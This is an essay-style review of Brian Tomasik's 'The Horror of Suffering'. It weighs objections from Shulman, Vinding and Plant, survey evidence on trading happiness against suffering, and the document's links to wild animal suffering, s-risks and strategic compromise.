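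Tomasik acknowledges that he is mainly describing his own reasons. He joked to friends that the essay might be "negatively convincing" for effective altruists, and he points out that most colleagues who share his priority rely on argument more than he does. He also wants to reassure readers who feel "bullied" by cleverer people into caring about superhappiness. The essay may help those readers keep a judgement they already hold, but someone who thinks superhappiness could outweigh torture will find little in it to change their mind.

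Several friends have told Tomasik that this approach is selfish, because it follows his emotions even though a superhappy being would be immensely grateful to exist. He repeats that beings who never exist miss nothing, and adds that there is no single correct way to compare the strength of different beings' preferences. He imagines a world where 99.99% of conscious creatures feel neither happiness nor suffering but desperately want more paperclips. He would still prevent the extreme suffering of the remaining 0.01%. Most readers would probably agree, but perhaps only because the paperclip enthusiasts feel nothing when they don't get more paperclips. The comparison is weak because superhappy beings would feel a great deal.

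Whether the judgement is a bias depends largely on whether there are moral facts. If there are, a judgement made without the relevant experience may be false, however attached to it someone is. Tomasik rejects moral realism, the view that such facts exist. In the original essay he uses "wrong" to mean roughly what further reflection would plausibly motivate a person not to do. Even on that definition, what he would think after further experience matters. His best defence is that reflection has no single outcome. He considers a proposal by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser to send out thousands of copies of oneself to hear arguments, have new experiences and then negotiate. The copies' advice could depend on how many had tried superhappiness. Omnizoid therefore needs to say which kind of reflection counts. Tomasik still needs a reason to prefer his present values to the ones reflection might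 produce, and he offers loyalty to those in agony.

### Equal intensity, unequal value

Vinding disputes the objection more directly in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the "evolutionary asymmetry objection" against suffering-focused ethics*. Even if the best possible pleasure and the worst possible suffering are equally intense, it does not follow that they matter equally. Vinding asks why anyone should assume that pleasure can outweigh suffering. Like Tomasik, he thinks nobody misses happiness that never exists, and he compares failing to create it to a victimless crime.

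Tomasik also doubts that pleasure is the opposite of pain. Evolution may have driven animals towards mates through cravings, without any state better than relief from them. Some philosophers in the tradition of Epicurus hold that complete freedom from disturbance is as good as experience gets. If they are right, superhappiness does not exist, so never having felt it cannot bias anyone's judgement. But this theory of pleasure is contested, and many people will find it does not fit their own experience of joy.

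Vinding is right that equal intensity does not establish equal value. But Shulman's fifth step is a prediction about what a better-informed person would care about, and it could be true even if nothing justifies that person's new values. Vinding replies that most people have not come close to the worst suffering either. Someone who had felt both extremes might therefore become more focused on suffering.

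Vinding also cites people who have known intense pleasure. Anthony DiGiovanni, another writer on suffering-focused ethics, still gives suffering priority over happiness that is clearly more intense. The meditator Roger Thisdell reports many states of unusual bliss but denies that pleasure exists as a positive. Such testimony is the right kind of evidence, but Vinding cites only people who agree with him, and none of them has felt superhappiness.

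Vinding suspects that other biases favour the symmetric view. He quotes Metzinger's claim that people have an "existence bias" and will do almost anything to go on living, which might lead them to believe that life's pleasures make up for its pains. That is plausible, but neither Vinding nor Shulman measures the size of the bias he describes. Without such measurements, nobody can tell which way people err overall.

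### What people say when asked

On 17 November 2015, Tomasik paid 100 people a dollar each to answer questions on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. For this survey, published as *A Small Mechanical Turk Survey on Ethics and Animal Welfare*, he asked them to imagine a genie who offers extra years of happy, youthful life at the end of their lives in return for one minute of burning now. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, around 45% of the 99 people whose answers he kept said no number of years would be enough. This was the most common answer, and Tomasik was surprised that so many people shared his aversion.

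The question had several flaws that could have inflated the number of refusals. Tomasik did not say that the genie was trustworthy or that the burns would heal. Some people may not want a longer life. The only numerical answer above 15 years was a range from 15 to a trillion trillion trillion, so someone who wanted 20 years had to choose the same answer as someone who wanted a billion billion. The enormous figure may also have made extreme demands seem normal.

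The blogger Scott Alexander put a related question to 1,090 people from Twitter and Tumblr in Slate Star Codex's *Survey Results* (2016). He asked how sure they would have to be of going to Heaven before they preferred a world with both Heaven and Hell to one where death ends in oblivion. Of the respondents, 320 (29%) said they would have to be certain, while 69 said they would accept certain damnation. Some readers explained that their answer depended on which Hell they pictured, and one found certain versions entertaining enough to accept 60/40 odds.

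People will accept ordinary hardship for a longer life. Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2025), in *For Shorter or Poorer*, surveyed 20,000 people in seven countries and found that they would spend no more than about two years in poverty to gain one extra year of life. The refusals in Tomasik's survey suggest that many people see extreme pain differently, although the two surveys' questions differ too much to compare the results directly.

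The most careful evidence comes from *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022), a peer-reviewed series of nine experiments. The first had 474 American participants. About half of them imagined a world where some people always feel as if they are falling in love and the rest always feel as if they are being tortured. On average, they said about 76% of people would have to be happy for the world to be better than nothing, or roughly three happy people for each tortured one. The other half judged the same mixture within each person's life and gave almost the same answer.

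Anyone who holds the threshold view should have answered 100%. Given the averages and spread that Caviola and colleagues report, at most a third of participants could have done so. The average participant gave suffering extra weight but accepted a world in which a quarter of the people are always in agony, which is far from Tomasik's position.

These ratios don't precisely measure moral weight, however. In a second experiment, participants saw a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the best bliss imaginable), with mild states at −1 and +1. The last column below gives the share of happy people needed if every unit of happiness and suffering counts equally.

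| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average share required to be happy | Share under equal weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Extreme | 72% | Just over 50% |
| Mild | Mild | 65% | Just over 50% |
| Mild | Extreme | 82% | About 99% |
| Extreme | Mild | 62% | About 1% |

Participants asked for far less happiness than equal weighting requires when mild happiness had to make up for extreme suffering, and far more when extreme happiness had to make up for mild suffering. They seem to have adjusted their answers only slightly for intensity, perhaps because nobody can picture a state a hundred times stronger than another.

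A third experiment comes closest to testing Shulman's objection. Caviola and colleagues told 278 people that the happiness was exactly as intense as the suffering, and that the people feeling them would regard an hour of each as neutral overall. Participants still wanted about 61% happiness on average. But the most common answer was 51%, and 37% answered 50% or 51%, compared with 20% in the earlier experiment with mild states. So people probably give suffering extra weight partly because they picture it as more intense, as Shulman would expect, but some of the extra weight may remain when the intensities are equal. The experiment used only mild states, so it does not show how people would weigh agony against equally intense bliss.

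The wording may also have raised the average. Bruers, an evaluator quoted in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, thinks the study is too quick to conclude that people give suffering more weight. In another experiment, 157 participants thought adding one extremely happy person improved a world about as much as adding one extremely unhappy person worsened it.

People demand much more happiness when they have to cause the suffering themselves. Caviola and colleagues describe a pilot study in which Rozin and Royzman asked 14 people about a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of similarly intense pleasure. All 14 refused to press it, and all but one said no number of beneficiaries would be enough. In a pilot by Caviola's team, 172 people wanted about 100 happy people for each unhappy one before they would press a button to create a world. These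 answers may reflect reluctance to harm someone as much as a judgement about how bad the suffering is. The same applies to answers to Tomasik's thought experiment about a button.

Contestabile (2022) suggests in *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* that the ratios are too low, because fairly comfortable Americans may underestimate other people's suffering. But they have not felt superhappiness either, and may underestimate that too.

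The surveys are evidence against the claim that Tomasik's aversion is abnormal, since a large minority seem to share it when the pain would be their own. They cannot show that the aversion is free of bias, because if evolution has skewed everyone's experience towards pain, Shulman would expect many people to refuse the genie. A better test would ask whether people who have felt more happiness give suffering less weight. Caviola and colleagues found no link between the share of happiness people required and how happy they were, while in the Slate Star Codex survey happier people were slightly more willing to put up with suffering to stay alive. Both results concern ordinary happiness, though, which is a poor proxy for superhappiness.

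Another question is how far moral philosophers should defer to popular opinion. A commenter on *The psychology of population ethics*, a forum post about the Caviola study, describes the case for deferring as the "500 million Elvis fans can't be wrong" approach. The study's participants preferred adding suffering people to a miserable world if this raised average welfare, a preference few philosophers would accept.

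People's choices about their own lives may not even reveal their own moral views. In Tomasik's survey, people who would refuse to burn whatever the reward were no less willing than others to create new universes that would probably contain life. With 99 respondents, he could easily have missed a modest link, but Alexander, with eleven times as many, similarly found almost no correlation between how much unhappiness people would accept to stay alive and whether they thought it good to create new beings.

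## From extreme pain to priorities, and how readers responded

Someone can agree that agony matters more than anything else and still not know what to do about it. Tomasik recommends no cause or policy in "The Horror of Suffering" and never discusses s-risks. He does mention in passing, in the version on Essays on Reducing Suffering, that the aim is to reduce "as much expected suffering as possible". Expected suffering is calculated by multiplying the suffering in each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome, then adding up the results. Under this aim, a small chance of an enormous amount of suffering can count for more than the certainty of a little.

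To get from there to wild animals and s-risks, the two causes most closely linked with Tomasik, a reader has to accept three more premises:

1. Suffering matters equally wherever and whenever it occurs, and whatever kind of being it occurs in.
2. The number of beings who suffer is vast, or could become vast.
3. People alive now can do something to lower it.

None of these follows from how bad agony is. A doctor could accept everything Tomasik says about pain and still reasonably spend her career on better anaesthesia if she doubts that insects feel anything, or that anyone can foresee how their actions will affect the world ten thousand years from now.

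### A zebra's life and a zebra's death

The number of wild animals is already vast. Tomasik argues that most animals die painfully, and that the most numerous are small and produce far more young than can survive. He concludes that nature plausibly contains more suffering than happiness.

In *The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case For Net Wild Animal Suffering*, the philosopher Michael Plant objects that this argument dwells on events such as being eaten alive and largely ignores the rest of an animal's life. One of Tomasik's examples is a zebra that takes six minutes to die. For that death to outweigh an otherwise good life of 25 years, the lifespan Plant assumes, each minute of dying would have to be about 2.19 million times as bad as the average minute of living was good. Plant finds that hard to believe. He adds that aliens who noticed only our illnesses, traffic jams and bereavements would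 be wrong to conclude that human lives contain more suffering than happiness.

The figure is too high on Plant's own assumptions. Plant assumes the zebra sleeps eight hours a day but still counts those hours, and excluding them lowers the figure to about 1.46 million. In a reply on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik points out that wild zebras live about nine years on average, which lowers it further to roughly 526,000. He concedes that the shorter lifespan makes little difference to Plant's argument.

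He mainly answers that the comparison depends on values as well as facts. He finds it "viscerally obvious" that one minute of being eaten alive by lions matters more than millions of minutes of mostly mild happiness, while others find the opposite obvious. He guesses that many people, perhaps a majority, would still judge a zebra's full 25-year life to be good on balance after learning more. He also suggests that, for the evolutionary reasons behind Shulman's objection, the pain might outweigh months or years of pleasure, but he is unsure that a zebra's feelings track its reproductive prospects so closely.

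Someone who holds the threshold view is not mistaken to look only at the zebra's death. If being eaten alive is past the threshold, the number of good years before it makes no difference. Plant's objection works against anyone who allows trade-offs, because they need to know how good the rest of the zebra's life was, and they cannot learn that from a vivid account of its death.

Plant also accuses Tomasik of a "bait and switch", because he uses a zebra to persuade readers that animals can suffer terribly, but most of the animals he counts are insects, which may feel much less or nothing at all. Tomasik agrees that animals with few offspring are generally more sentient. He still thinks small animals matter more in total, perhaps by several orders of magnitude, because land invertebrates together weigh more than all vertebrates and probably have far more neurons. His argument would be easier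 to defend if it used fish, which also lose most of their young early and which most people accept can suffer.

Tomasik denies that there is any fact about how the sizes of pains and pleasures compare. Plant replies that Tomasik then cannot claim, as a matter of fact, that nature contains more suffering than happiness. This seems right, and Tomasik more or less accepts it. He says the claim is shorthand for the idea that major sources of suffering in the wild might persuade even someone who is not a negative utilitarian that the balance is bad.

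The balance matters mainly for the proposal to destroy habitats so that fewer animals are born. As Plant says, nobody has to settle it before relieving suffering that they can relieve cheaply. Plant thinks money is probably better spent on farm animals than on wild ones. Tomasik largely agrees about direct help in the near term, if reducing wild populations is not an option. But he thinks research and advocacy on wild animals could still achieve a lot, partly because they might affect whether people in the far future run simulated ecosystems full of suffering animals.

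### Suffering beyond Earth

Besides simulated ecosystems, Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, worries that settlers could spread animals to other planets, and that advanced AI could rely on vast numbers of simple learning programs that suffer, which he calls "suffering subroutines". There may also be sources of suffering that nobody has thought of. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* adds that future rulers might cause suffering on purpose, as dictators have done.

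Tomasik estimates about a 70% chance that space colonisation would cause more suffering than it prevents. This estimate leaves out happiness, so the future could still be mostly happy. His main reason is that life on a planet uses a tiny fraction of its star's energy. A civilisation that captured more of that energy could run far more minds, and would probably create more suffering than it removed even if it rescued every suffering animal on every planet. This makes the second premise plausible, but the 70% is only a guess.

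Tomasik uses invented numbers to test the reply that humans should settle space before less compassionate aliens do. He assumes that colonisation causes half a unit of suffering if human values guide it and one unit otherwise, and that humans have a 50% chance of losing control of their own colonisation. Human colonisation would then cause 0.75 units on average, so colonising first would reduce suffering only if the chance of aliens arriving later was above 75%, which Tomasik finds hard to defend. He admits that different assumptions could reverse the result.

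According to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, Tomasik ran a Facebook poll in July 2013 to choose a name for a new organisation that would study future suffering. It was founded that month as the Foundational Research Institute. The EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk* entry dates its current name to March 2020.

Some readers credit Tomasik with coining "s-risk". In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor write that he "essentially coined the term". But Tomasik's essay on these risks does not use the abbreviation, which Althaus and Gloor define. Tomasik therefore deserves credit for the idea and the longer phrase, though the abbreviation probably comes from the 2016 article.

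Althaus and Gloor also defend the third premise. They argue that steering away from the worst futures may be easier than creating an excellent one, which requires getting almost everything right, and that very few people were working on the problem. These are reasons to look for ways to reduce s-risks, but not evidence that anyone has found one. They add that even if each route to astronomical suffering is unlikely, the chance that at least one happens may be fairly high. The same reasoning applies to accidental happiness, as they acknowledge, so it favours their priority only if suffering gets more weight or is easier to produce by accident. They believe it is easier to produce, because few ways of arranging matter would yield anything people value highly.

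### How much must suffering count?

None of this requires the claim that happiness can never outweigh agony. On Reducing Suffering, Tomasik says it is plausible that a space-faring future would contain about 10, or maybe 100, units of happiness for each unit of suffering. Whether such a future is good overall depends on how heavily one weighs the suffering:

| Weight given to suffering | Total if the ratio is 10 to 1 | Total if the ratio is 100 to 1 |
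|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9 | +99 |
| 10 | 0 | +90 |
| 1,000 | −990 | −900 |

Someone who gives suffering a weight of 1,000 would consider the future bad on either guess, even though they think enough happiness could outweigh any suffering. But the result depends heavily on the guess. Althaus and Gloor report that some prominent effective altruists have privately put the ratio at a million to one, which would make the total +999,000 even at that weight. Althaus and Gloor think this ratio is far too optimistic because so much could go wrong in ways nobody has foreseen. Tomasik does not derive his own figures either, so a reader has little basis for choosing between the estimates.

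Such ratios also assume an exchange rate between happiness and suffering. Althaus and Gloor treat extreme happiness as roughly as good as extreme suffering is bad. Someone who already counts agony as 1,000 units and then gives suffering a weight of 1,000 has counted the same concern twice.

A person can also give priority to reducing s-risks while believing that the future will be good. Suppose the 100-to-1 future has an even chance of happening, and the same money could either raise that chance by one percentage point or cut the suffering in that future by a fifth. If suffering has a weight of 1, raising the chance is worth 0.99 units and cutting the suffering is worth 0.1. With a weight of 10, the values are 0.9 and 1, so cutting the suffering is slightly better, even though the future still scores +90. Nobody knows whether money could achieve either result, but the example shows that a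 modest weight can change what someone should do.

For Tomasik, it hardly matters whether the threshold view is true. He is unsure whether one minute of burning alive would take billions of years of happiness to outweigh or could not be outweighed at all. A billion years is about 500 trillion minutes, so even the first position counts such suffering hundreds of trillions of times as heavily as the same duration of happiness. Althaus and Gloor imagine a future with 10²⁵ unhappy beings and 10³⁵ happy ones, or ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one. If the unhappy beings were in agony of that kind for as long as the others were happy, Tomasik would have to call this future terrible on either position, though most people who give suffering extra weight would not.

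### Compromise and persuasion

Neither the Center on Long-Term Risk nor the Center for Reducing Suffering endorses bringing about human extinction, even though extinction may seem good if the future is likely to be bad. Althaus and Gloor ask people concerned about s-risks to complement efforts to keep humanity alive rather than fight them.

Tomasik's reasons for this are mostly strategic. Someone will probably keep developing the technology to colonise space whatever critics do, and trying to stop them would make enemies of the people best placed to prevent suffering there. He would rather bargain, with suffering reducers accepting colonisation and its supporters agreeing to stronger safeguards. The two sides could also cancel donations that work against each other and fund something they both want. He compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players can each gain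 by betraying the other but do better if both cooperate. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments, the best strategies never betrayed first, though Tomasik would allow temporary retaliation if the other side refused to compromise. He resisted this cooperative approach until Shulman persuaded him, though he still rejects Shulman's objection about superhappiness.

These reasons depend on the balance of power. They would be much weaker if people who wanted to prevent colonisation became strong enough to do it. In "The Horror of Suffering" Tomasik gives a broader case for restraint, which he calls epistemic modesty, meaning that one should give weight to other people's views as well as one's own. He distinguishes three levels:

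- People should defer to others about how bad different kinds of suffering are. Someone who would rather vomit than endure an hour of nausea should not assume that everyone would.
- They should consider how others weigh suffering against other things, such as staying alive.
- They should perhaps give some weight to moral systems that they reject.

Tomasik calls the third level controversial because it raises the question of whether to give weight to Hitler's values. But he thinks that if almost everyone is still horrified by a view after hearing the arguments for it, the person who holds it is more likely to be the one who is mistaken. A footnote illustrates this with a joke about a man whose wife phones to warn him that a car is going the wrong way on the motorway, and who replies that there are hundreds of them.

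Majorities have been wrong before, and Tomasik gives past attitudes to gay marriage and animal suffering as examples. He proposes challenging majority views "first in the realm of ideas" and acting on an unpopular view only after it has gained support. He thinks suffering reducers should not push for policies that most intelligent people still regard as evil once they understand the case for them. This would rule out trying to end humanity, and probably large-scale habitat destruction too, but people could still argue for either.

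The advice seems to conflict with the rest of the essay, where Tomasik says that he takes "a hard line" and does not want his values to drift. The two are consistent if the hard line concerns what he cares about and the modesty concerns what he does. But the third level goes further. If other people's lasting horror is evidence that someone is making a mistake, it should also make that person less sure of their values. Tomasik gives some weight to the reactions of people horrified by his conclusions but little to the views of people who think superhappiness could outweigh torture.

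### Readers of the essay

Hardly any of the critics discussed so far reply to "The Horror of Suffering" itself. Plant responds to Tomasik's work on wild animals, and the dispute with Shulman began elsewhere. The direct responses are mostly brief and come from people who already had some sympathy with Tomasik.

Knutsson (2015) wrote a supplement to Tomasik's companion page of depictions and cites the essay only in a footnote. He says he did not understand for a long time how bad extreme suffering was and had to search for the information. The supplement adds cases worse than Tomasik's, though Knutsson had not verified them. He also argues that describing torture by the physical injury leaves out much of what makes it terrible, because fear, shame and grief can combine with the pain. This argument strengthens the case that people underestimate extreme suffering.

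One forum reader used the word "Tomasikian" to describe exercises in which people imagine real cases of extreme suffering and take the sufferer's desperation seriously. When someone asked what the word meant, the reader linked to the essay and quoted the passage where Tomasik denies that morality is an intellectual game. The same reader said that the strongest case against preventing extinction came from a sort of "Tomasik on my shoulder". After another commenter pointed out that the organisations in this field do not support extinction, the reader clarified that Tomasik does not either.

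A later blog post, shared on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the same passage. Its writer learned how bad extreme suffering is from reading negative utilitarian blogs at school, and cites this to argue for donations to help shrimp and other animals. But the writer rejects Tomasik's strongest claim and believes that some amount of good can outweigh even the worst torture. One person replied that they think about the quotation almost every day.

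Both quoted the appeal to take suffering seriously, and neither took up the argument that emotions become incomparable at some level of agony. Tomasik's language moved the blogger a long way towards Tomasik's priorities without convincing them of the threshold view. We can't tell from a few forum comments how typical this response is.

### Responses to the wider case

Other readers have responded to the idea behind the essay without mentioning the essay itself. One forum writer deliberately underwent intense pain as a reminder of how urgent it is to prevent suffering, and afterwards gave even more priority to the worst pains. A commenter worried that people who expose themselves to extreme suffering, but not to extreme happiness or tranquillity, will predictably come to care more about suffering, and cited Shulman's point that much stronger pleasures may be possible.

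The writer offered to try extreme pleasure as well, if anyone could suggest a way. The commenter knew of no method that was cheap, legal, quick and safe, and thought that any extreme experience could make people's judgement worse. If so, such experiments are a poor way to settle the dispute. The commenter had also been through extreme suffering, after years of depression and anxiety, and still cared about happiness and suffering roughly equally. This is only one person's report, but it counts against the idea that anyone who has suffered enough will agree with Tomasik.

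Tomasik's work on animals has had a more visible influence. The philosopher Peter Singer had considered wild animal suffering too speculative to include in earlier editions of *Animal Liberation*. In a 2023 interview, Singer said that work by Tomasik, Oscar Horta and Catia Faria had influenced his decision to discuss it in *Animal Liberation Now*.
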